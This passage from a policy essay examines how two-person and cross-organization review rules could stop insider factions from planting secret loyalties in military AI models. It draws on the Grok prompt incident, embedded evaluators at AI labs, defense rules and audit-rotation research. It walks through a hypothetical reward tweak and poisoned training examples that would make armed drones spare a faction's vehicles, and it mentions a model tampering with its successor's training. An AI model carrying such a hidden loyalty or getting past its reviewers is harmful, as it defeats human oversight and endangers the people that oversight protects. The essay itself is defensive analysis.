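AI companies adopted two-person rules mainly to stop people from stealing their models. In July 2023 Anthropic called for two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host and deploy advanced AI. It described how this already worked at large technology companies, where no employee has permanent access to critical systems and anyone who needs access asks a coworker for it temporarily and gives a business reason. In 2024 OpenAI described a system in which staff needed approval from more than one person to reach storage that held model weights. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, its more than 100 controls included two-party authorization for access to model weights.

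None of these public accounts describes a rule that approvers must come from different teams or that requesters can't choose a friendly one. The companies may have stricter internal rules, but letting people choose which coworker to ask makes collusion easy, because most will ask someone they know. Anthropic's 2025 standard also wasn't meant to stop a faction of well-placed employees. Shortly before it took effect, the company amended its policy to exclude attacks by insiders who already had access to systems that process the weights.

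### How someone changed Grok without review

On 14 May 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning someone had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. The new instructions required a particular response on a political topic. Whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process for prompt changes.

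xAI didn't name the person or explain how they got around the review, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone helped. Three months earlier, Grok had received instructions to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder said that an employee had made that change without asking anyone.

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so that employees couldn't change them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI blamed a software update that had exposed the bot to old instructions for 16 hours. It didn't describe the update as unauthorized. The same month, the US Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million.

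A pairing rule would not have stopped the change to Grok in May, because the change never reached a reviewer. The customs ring at Toamasina got around random assignment in a similar way, by keeping declarations out of the lottery. Grok's users noticed the change within hours because the bot kept raising the same subject. A change to a military model's training, however, might have no visible effect until the situation it was meant for arises.

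### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In late 2026 some developers began letting outside specialists work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this practice. Until recently, outside testers often got only the finished model, shortly before its release. That may be too late, because a company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a harmful model could tamper with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't judge by testing the model. Testing just before release may also come too late to catch a faction, which would act while the model was still in training.

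Anthropic has given the most access, to a team from METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers might lose control of AI agents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls this access "employee-like". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to a Ukrainian news report on the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the researchers publish, but it can make them remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

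Anthropic chose METR but doesn't fund it. METR relies mostly on donations and declines donations from employees of leading AI companies, though it accepts significant free use of those companies' models.

METR had less freedom in earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on a company document, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it didn't remove anything. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how much they rested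 on the missing evidence, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust. A defense ministry would presumably redact even more.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has.

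The evaluators' lack of authority seems the more serious problem here. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described their role as verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess its models and training. They can embarrass Anthropic, but a change doesn't require their signature. Publicity can be a strong sanction against a company that depends on customers and investors, but it is much weaker against a classified program, where the report itself might be secret.

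### OpenAI's four assessors and the White House deadline

OpenAI signed up four outside assessors in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will study how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behavior. They can read the private reasoning of a handful of models, along with many records of past training. Transluce is taking no payment, though OpenAI provides the computing and equipment. OpenAI approves each staff member after screening for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. It also decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish which requests it refused.

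Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It also can't stop a model's release, but its unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has the authority to delay one. Reporting to a committee could also suit military models, which would never reach the public either, but it would work only if the committee had a different superior from the people who built the model.

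Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for undermining the company's controls, and whether anyone could detect it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) says that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This restriction could matter a great deal in a conspiracy, where an employee's private warning may be the only evidence. Apollo can at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

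METR's task at OpenAI is to look for bad behavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from graded attempts. It sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies how models work internally, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so Mowshowitz thinks the work looks a lot like contracting. He welcomes all four choices but argues that the terms fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

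On 3 December 2026 Reuters reported a White House announcement that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitment is voluntary and comes from an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until the end of January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know those standards. Each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did before the reform. An auditor with a reputation to protect may do better than the Gujarat auditors did, but it has the same incentive to please the company that pays it.

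### What defense ministries require

The 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires three senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before formal development starts, and three to approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Exempt weapons include some that defend bases and ships under human supervision.

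This is a kind of cross-organization rule, since a policy official, a weapons buyer and a military officer have different jobs and careers. But the defense secretary is above all three, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also deals more with whole weapons than with the small changes that make up a model pipeline. A weapon needs a new senior review if a change to its algorithms or intended targets fundamentally affects its purpose or use. Smaller changes, including those that come from machine learning, need new testing. A faction that wanted to avoid the senior review would naturally describe its change as small.

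Congress created a separate office for testing major weapons under realistic conditions, with a director who reports to the defense secretary and to Congress. This gives the testers some distance from the people who build a weapon. But in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half, which shows how much control a shared superior keeps over a nominally independent reviewer.

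The most relevant guidance on software updates comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency whose catalog of security controls the Defense Department uses. The catalog includes a two-person rule called "dual authorization". In a note on the rule, the agency advises organizations to consider rotating the duty among staff to reduce the risk of collusion. However, the control is optional and isn't in any of the agency's standard sets, and the note doesn't cover choosing people at random or from separate organizations.

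Britain's defense ministry published JSP 936, its main rules on dependable AI, in November 2024. The rules require each major part of the ministry to appoint a senior officer responsible for AI and require higher-level approval for the riskiest projects, which involves more senior people without creating separate reviewers.

Neither the American directive nor the British rules require the two people who approve a routine model update to come from different organizations. Individual programs may require it under classified procedures or contracts.

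There is also pressure to approve models faster. The Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A second organization would have to review a model it had not helped to build within those 30 days.

### A supplier as a security risk

Governments may also see an outside organization's influence over a military model as a danger in itself. In early 2026 the Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use the model for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk. The department's lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable or alter its models before or during military operations.

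An Anthropic executive told a court in March that the company had no remote off switch, couldn't log in to military systems, and could update the model only with the approval of the government and the government's cloud provider.

In August, a federal court in California held that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to a November account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

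Anthropic was a supplier with its own views about how the military should use its product, whereas a reviewer checks changes for sabotage. But a private reviewer who can refuse an update also has influence over a military model, and a ministry could use the same reasoning to exclude that reviewer. An official from another government agency would be harder to portray as a threat.

Limiting the reviewer's power would help too. A reviewer who held only one of the keys needed to release an update could still block an urgent repair, but couldn't turn off a weapon in the middle of a battle.

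The arrangement the executive described is a kind of cross-organization rule, since the supplier has to produce an update and the government has to accept it. It would stop a faction inside the company only if the government could recognize a harmful update. Secret loyalties are hard to find in a finished model, so the government's reviewer would also need to see the training data and grading instructions, which suppliers regard as trade secrets.

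### Buying from several suppliers

Some researchers would divide control among several models as well as several reviewers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and that no one person direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. It also wants several independent groups to test each model, and security inside AI companies to hold even against senior executives. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that the government could buy jointly from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and use each company's models to check the work of the others.

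How much it helps to use several suppliers depends on how the military uses their models. Suppose each supplier has a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) of delivering a model with a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, there is a 5 percent chance that the whole drone fleet is disloyal. With three suppliers that each control a third of the fleet, the chance that all of it is disloyal falls to about 1 in 8,000, but the chance that at least a third of it is disloyal rises to 14 percent. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A third of the fleet might therefore be enough for a coup, unless the other two thirds were able and willing to resist.

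If two suppliers' models have to agree before a drone fires on a target, one disloyal model can't order an attack alone, but it can still prevent one by refusing to agree. Requiring two human reviewers to agree involves the same tradeoff. The models' independence is also doubtful if the suppliers buy training data from the same contractor or share a cloud provider.

Banerjee and Aarne focus more on security within one developer. They rate insider attacks as moderately likely, and worry about junior engineers as well as executives, because the engineers handle the data and weights directly and attract less attention. They want to require more than one person to authorize important changes, and to keep tamper-proof logs of who approved a model, how it was tested and how it was meant to behave. But they don't propose a rule for who should be paired with whom.

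They also recommend dividing up knowledge of the data filters, so that one team might look for spam while another looks for hidden messages. An insider on either team then wouldn't know how to get poisoned data past both. They admit that this reduces productivity and concentrates power in the few people who understand each part. Dividing knowledge also weakens random assignment. If only four people understand a filter, there are only six possible pairs of reviewers, and a faction with two of those people has a one in six chance of filling both seats in a random draw.

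More ambitiously, a second organization could check the training itself. Training normally involves some randomness, so repeating a run doesn't produce exactly the same model. If developers could make runs exactly repeatable, an outside agency could repeat the training with the approved data and settings and compare the results. Any difference would mean that someone had slipped in an unapproved change. Banerjee and Aarne call this promising but say that it needs more research. Repeating a whole run would take about as much computing as the original.

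### One change to a drone model

The methods of choosing reviewers can be compared by how each would handle the same harmful change. In a hypothetical example, an army unit is training a model to fly small armed drones. After each simulated mission, a program awards the drone 10 points for hitting an enemy vehicle and subtracts 100 for hitting a friendly one. An engineer proposes awarding 20 points whenever the drone holds its fire on a vehicle with a certain orange panel on the roof.

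The engineer describes this as protection against friendly fire, but the panels belong to troops loyal to the unit's commander. Because the 20 points outweigh the 10, the drone would learn to spare those vehicles even if they were attacking the government.

Suppose the pool is again 20 army and 20 navy reviewers, ten of the army reviewers serve in this unit, and the engineer isn't a reviewer. A civilian agency, such as the Energy Department with its weapons laboratories, has another 20 people who could do the work. The first two rows of the table give the chance that a faction fills both seats. The last two rows cover officials who don't review changes but can pressure or replace reviewers.

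| Who wants the change | Two from the unit | Two at random from the pool | One army, one navy | One army, one civilian agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reviewers in the unit | 62% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Four army reviewers (two in the unit) and four navy reviewers | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| The defense secretary | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| The president | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

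Review within the unit gives almost no protection against the commander, because all ten reviewers would depend on the commander for orders and performance reports, even if none of them shared the commander's aims.

A lottery over the whole pool greatly reduces the commander's chances but doesn't eliminate them. About 6 percent of draws would still pick two people from the unit, and the commander could pressure both, whether or not they belonged to the faction. The program could prevent this by allowing at most one reviewer from the unit that wrote the change.

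Pairing an army reviewer with a navy reviewer leaves one of the two reviewers outside the commander's control. Against a political movement with members in both services, this pairing is slightly worse than the plain lottery. The defense secretary could also reassign a navy reviewer who refused to cooperate.

A reviewer from the Energy Department answers to a different secretary, so the defense secretary would have to persuade another department to cooperate. The zeros in the last column depend on the faction having nobody in the civilian agency. If the political movement recruited two of the agency's 20 reviewers, its chance of filling both seats would be 2 percent. The president can dismiss both secretaries, so stopping a president would take a court or Congress, within the limits the Constitution sets.

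These odds also assume that an honest reviewer would recognize the problem. An army reviewer might know whose vehicles carry orange panels, while a navy or civilian reviewer would probably have to ask. Any of them could notice that the bonus for holding fire is larger than the reward for hitting an enemy, and that it applies even when the vehicle is shooting. They could also ask for two short training runs, one with the old grading and one with the new, and compare how the drones treat vehicles with and without panels.

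A clever engineer would leave the panel out of the grading program and, if people grade some of the missions by hand, could instead add a few hundred examples in which drones that spared vehicles with panels happened to get high scores. No single example would look wrong. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes. Those documents went into an earlier stage of training, so the number may not carry over to graded missions, but the experiment suggests that reviewers should check a small batch of examples as carefully as a change to the grading rules.

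## What rotation and separation cost

Rules about who may review a change can overload some reviewers and leave others with time to spare. Suppose a program makes 200 changes to its models each week, and each change needs two reviews of two hours. That is 800 hours of work a week. If any of the 40 people in the pool may do any review, the work can be split evenly, and each person spends 20 hours a week on reviews and has half the week for other duties.

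Suppose the army supplies 30 of the 40 reviewers and the navy ten, and every change needs one reviewer from each service. Each service then has to provide 400 hours a week, which is about 13 hours from each army reviewer and 40 from each navy reviewer. If one navy reviewer is ill for a week, 20 changes have to wait, and the navy group has no spare hours to catch up.

If navy reviewers have other duties and can manage only 20 hours each, they could handle 100 changes a week, half of what the engineers submit. After ten weeks, 1,000 changes would be waiting, and a new one would wait ten weeks for review. The rule would prevent army reviewers from helping even though they would have time.

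### How long approval already takes

Before the US armed forces can use new software, a senior official has to accept its remaining security risks by signing an authorization to operate. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, searched public and internal government records for benchmarks on how long authorization takes and found none. A cybersecurity firm that surveyed 20 projects found waits of up to 36 months. A working group's guide, quoted by FedTech (2025), says a first authorization takes six months to three years and that the delay sometimes adds more than $1.5 million to a system's cost.

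Much of this time seems to pass before anyone examines the software. According to Carroll, program managers can spend months finding an official with authority over their kind of system, getting access to that official's document portal and working out what the official wants to see. These officials may have only a handful of staff to cover hundreds of systems. Assigning reviewers automatically and publishing a list of what they check would remove some of these delays, whether or not a program also required a second reviewer.

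The shortage of officials also weakens security. Managers go "authorizing official shopping", looking for anyone who has time for their system, which leads them towards officials who seem to ask for less. The polluting plants in Gujarat similarly chose lenient auditors. If a pairing rule makes reviewers scarce, engineers will want to pick whoever is free, and a faction could exploit this.

Separate organizations can also repeat each other's work. An Air Force official's authorization doesn't bind the Army, whose officials may want different evidence in a different format. Carroll writes that programs often give up on reusing the first set of documents and start again. If two services agreed on one form and one set of tests, a second review would take little more time than reading the completed form and test results.

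Automation has produced the largest time savings. In 2021, a one-line code change held up an Army contact-tracing app in a six-month security review, according to the DVIDS military news report *ArCTIC platform reduces program authorization time from months to hours*. The Army then built automated checks that cut approval from seven months to an average of two hours. Carroll cautions that such claims generally come from programs that have already done the slow preparatory work.

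The armed forces are also moving away from approving each update. In 2018 an Air Force software unit, Kessel Run, obtained a continuous authorization, in which an official approves the process that produces updates and then accepts updates that pass its checks. Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the Army was almost ready to introduce its own version by April 2026. Continuous authorization suits ordinary security patches better than changes to a model's training, because a grading rule that rewards a drone for sparing vehicles with orange panels may contain no security flaw for a scanner to find.

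### What a new reviewer has to learn

Rotation wastes expertise when it moves people to work they don't know. Suppose a reviewer needs two months (an invented figure) to understand a new model well enough to spot problems. If all 40 reviewers changed models every year, they would spend a sixth of their time learning, the equivalent of losing about seven reviewers. If they changed every three years, the loss would be about two.

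The best measurements of rotation's effects come from accounting. Since the early 2000s, American law has required the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over after five years. In *Audit Partner Rotation and Financial Reporting Quality*, Litt, Sharma and colleagues (2014) compared the first two years under a new partner with the last two under the old one. Financial reports were worse under the new partner, especially at larger clients. At the four biggest accounting firms the problems came mostly in the first year, while at smaller firms they lasted at least three years.

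Later American research found smaller effects. Gipper, Hail and Leuz, in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the audit regulator's data for 2008 to 2014 and found no evidence that audits get worse the longer a partner stays, and little sign that a new partner notices what the old one missed. *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* found no material improvement after a change of partner. That study covered 171 mandatory rotations between 2003 and 2019, according to CFO Dive, and found some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely in the first year or years afterwards.

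Results from other countries are more favorable to rotation. In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) used confidential Chinese data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partner may have been more careful because a successor would soon see the work. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, Federsel (2024) found evidence from Europe in favor of replacing the whole audit firm.

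Fresh eyes may therefore improve reviews, but this benefit is too uncertain to justify rotation by itself. The main reason to rotate reviewers has to be preventing collusion.

Accounting firms also spend money to limit the losses from rotation. Gipper and colleagues found that audit hours rose after a handover while fees fell, so the firms absorbed at least part of the cost. Some firms had the next partner shadow the outgoing one before the handover. Handovers appeared more disruptive when several members of the audit team were new to the client, so there is reason to stagger reviewers' terms, as French joint auditors do.

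Pittman, Wang and Wu studied 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming auditors in China and found no evidence that close ties between them harmed audits, CUHK Business School reports. Such ties therefore seem harmless in ordinary audits, but a military program should still not let departing reviewers choose their successors, because a faction could use that choice to keep its own people in the role.

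Very short terms may discourage people from learning the job. Italy makes companies change their audit firm after nine years and the lead partner after seven, so a firm's second lead partner on a client may have only two years. *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality* (2026) predicts that a partner with so little time will put less effort into getting to know the client. A reviewer assigned to a model for three months would have the same reason to put less effort into learning about it.

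Unplanned departures can be worse than scheduled ones. A study of 20 large American accounting firms, described by the University at Buffalo (2025), found that constant staff changes threatened audit quality and raised clients' costs. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compared Brazilian towns where a new party had narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where the old party had narrowly kept it, which should have been alike in most other ways. The new parties replaced many officials, including school staff, and pupils' test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower. A loss of 0.08 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th. Scores did not show this drop in local schools that the town didn't run.

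*Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the Brazilian result but found no effect on test scores in Chile with the same method. The harm probably depends on how many people leave and who replaces them. Rotating reviewers on a published schedule, with a handover, should do less harm than staff turnover in a town hall after an election.

All of these people changed clients, employers or jobs. Rotating pairs can require much less relearning, because if 40 reviewers keep working on the same model and only change partners, none of them has to learn anything new about the model. This protects less against collusion, since reviewers who stay for years also get to know the engineers, though random assignment would limit the favors they could trade.

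### Vetoes and empty seats

Giving several organizations a veto can stop changes that nearly everyone would benefit from. Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, analyze this as an "anticommons", in which a resource goes underused because several people can each keep everyone out. This is the opposite of a commons, which is overused because many people may use it and nobody can keep others out.

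An invented example shows why. Suppose each reviewer's organization can ask for extra work, such as tests it wants for its own purposes, in return for approving a change. The most extra work the engineers will do for a change is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 hours, and they abandon the change if asked for more. If only one organization has a veto, it gets the most work by asking for 50 hours per change, and the engineers abandon half of their changes.

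With two vetoes, each organization does best by asking for about 33 hours, given what the other asks. The total rises to 67 hours, and the engineers abandon two-thirds of their changes. With *n* vetoes, each organization asks for 100/(*n* + 1) hours, and only 1 in *n* + 1 changes survives. The organizations also lose, because each ignores that its demands drive away changes that would have benefited the other. The extra work averages 22 hours per proposed change for both organizations together, compared with 25 hours when there is one veto.

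This happens only if reviewers can bargain. A program can prevent much of it by letting reviewers refuse a change for specific reasons, such as an unexplained effect on the model, and by forbidding them to attach unrelated conditions.

Reviewers may also block good changes without wanting anything in return. Carroll points out that an official who authorizes software risks blame if attackers later break in, while one who delays it faces no penalty, so refusing or asking for more documents is the safe choice. Adding a second person with the same incentive would make approval even harder.

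The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign-finance law, shows how divided control can stop an agency from acting. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and most important decisions need four votes. When each party holds three seats, a party-line vote on a complaint ends in a tie, and the commission can't pursue it. This design keeps either party from using the agency against the other, but it also lets some violations go unpunished.

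The Federal Election Commission currently has too few members to do its job. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026) reports that by October 2026 it had two members and could not enforce the law. By December it had gone 19 months without enough members to hold a meeting on possible violations, the longest such stretch in half a century, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Federal Campaign Watchdog Hobbled as 2028 Race Looms* (2026). The pending cases involve hundreds of political figures, including the president, who nominates new commissioners. The commission will probably have to dismiss dozens of complaints.

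If an empty seat stops all changes to a model, whoever appoints reviewers could likewise freeze the model for 19 months by leaving a seat empty. Each organization could reduce this risk by naming several substitutes in advance and drawing one by lot when a reviewer leaves.

Ties need a different remedy. The defense authorization act for 2026 set deadlines for software authorizations, required officials to justify delays in writing and created a way to appeal when an approval stalls. Carroll thinks it is too early to know whether these measures will change how officials behave. Under a pairing rule, appeals up the chain of command have a serious drawback because they can leave the decision to the reviewers' common superior. Sending the dispute to a second pair from the same two organizations would preserve the separation.

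### More people with access

A larger pool also gives more people access to secrets, and one disloyal reviewer can leak them without the partner needed to approve a harmful change. If each reviewer had a 0.1 percent chance per year of leaking the program's data (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 3.9 percent with 40 reviewers and 4.9 percent with 50.

A larger reviewer pool increases the risk of leaks, but it may reduce the chance that a lottery fills both seats with members of the same faction. If the pool grows from 40 to 50 and the faction stays at eight, that chance falls from 3.6 percent to 2.3 percent. If two of the newcomers join the faction, the chance is 3.7 percent, and the program has taken on the extra risk of leaks without making collusion less likely.

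Rotating reviewers in and out of the pool increases the number of people who know the program's secrets, even when the pool stays the same size. If a pool of 40 replaced everyone once a year, 200 people would have seen the data within five years. Changing partners within the pool avoids this.

Arranging access also takes time. More than half of the projects in the cybersecurity firm's survey had delays in getting passwords or portal access. Access is even harder to arrange for models that use raw intelligence, because intelligence agencies restrict that data to protect their sources and require their own authorization. Reviewers could at least use locked-down terminals that let them read the training data and run tests but not copy the model's weights.

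### The case for speed

The Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, argued for speed in its January 2026 AI strategy. It describes military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, in which "speed wins". It expects forces using models that are months or years old to fall behind, so it sets a 30-day deadline for adopting new commercial models. It accepts that faster deployment carries risks but argues that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

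The strategy lists testing, certification and authorizations to operate among the "blockers" to eliminate. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted by Air University, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

Some evidence supports this view. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes to known software problems were waiting for authorization. Slow approval can also leave security holes open after engineers have written the fix. Carroll attributes Ukraine's ability to keep fighting through Russian cyberattacks to the rapid adoption of commercial technology, not to decade-long procurement programs or compliance procedures.

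These examples show that delay can kill people, though they don't show that every check does more harm than good. The strategy also weighs speed against "imperfect alignment", which suggests accidental faults, but someone who plants a secret loyalty chooses when it will do harm. Fast deployment could help that person, since the strategy aims to give leading models to all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel.

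If the pairing rule is only department policy, the board could waive it. A faction with influence over the board would then not need either reviewer's approval. Congress could prevent this by putting the rule in a statute. As a weaker safeguard, the department could require two people from separate organizations to sign any waiver.

How much delay to accept depends on how often the rule prevents something serious. Suppose a program makes 10,000 changes a year, about the 200 a week in the earlier example, and a faction tries to make one of them harmful. If all eight faction members are among the army's 20 reviewers, the attempt succeeds 14.7 percent of the time when the army reviews its own changes, while a navy reviewer would stop it. The rule therefore prevents about one success per 68,000 changes, and is worth having only if that success would do more harm than delaying 68,000 ordinary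 changes. If the program could limit the rule to the 200 changes a year most likely to plant a secret loyalty, it would delay only about 1,400 changes for each success prevented.

### Ways to reduce the delay

That calculation supports reserving the strictest pairing for the most consequential changes, which would also help with the workload. If a tenth of the 200 weekly changes needed one army and one navy reviewer, and a lottery over the whole pool assigned reviewers to the rest, each navy reviewer would work 22 hours a week and each army reviewer 19.

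Carroll proposes something similar for software. Every service would accept most systems that another had authorized, but systems on a "no list", such as nuclear command and control, would still go through the full procedure. Nobody has tried this across the armed forces, so the main evidence that it would work is Carroll's opinion as a specialist.

The difficulty is deciding which changes are consequential. Current rules may require officials to review "significant" changes to authorized software again, but no rule defines the word precisely. Carroll describes managers who must either wait months for an answer or release an update and hope to be forgiven later. It would be safer to sort changes by what they affect and apply the strict pairing to any that affect training data or grading instructions, however small they look. Putting a random sample of the other changes through the same procedure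 would show how often the sorting misses a consequential one.

Legislatures can let urgent action go ahead and require review afterwards, as the emergency rules for German troop deployments and American wiretaps show. Those rules are weak evidence that the same approach would be safe for AI models, because engineers may build further updates on an emergency change before anyone reviews it. Reversing the change would then mean reversing those updates too. Reviewing a change later also takes as many hours as reviewing it first, so emergency approvals wouldn't relieve the ten overworked navy reviewers.

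A duty roster might make most exceptions unnecessary. If one navy reviewer is on call each week, each of the ten serves about once every ten weeks, and an urgent change can get its normal two reviews within hours. The program should draw up the roster at random and keep it from the engineers, so that a faction can't time its emergency for a week when a friend is on call.

Adding ten reviewers to the navy's pool, the smaller one, would cut each reviewer's load there from 40 hours a week to 20, but finding them could be hard. Carroll writes that few people combine knowledge of current threats, software and the military mission, and that the government's program for authorizing cloud services considers hiring and keeping staff its greatest risk.

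Better tools could have the same effect as more people. If they cut a review from two hours to one, the original ten navy reviewers would each need only 20 hours a week, and nobody new would need a clearance. The Pentagon is already testing AI agents that take over some of the paperwork for software authorizations, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times*. Automating forms is fairly safe. Having one agent summarize each change for both reviewers would be riskier, because anything the agent left out would be missing from both reviews.
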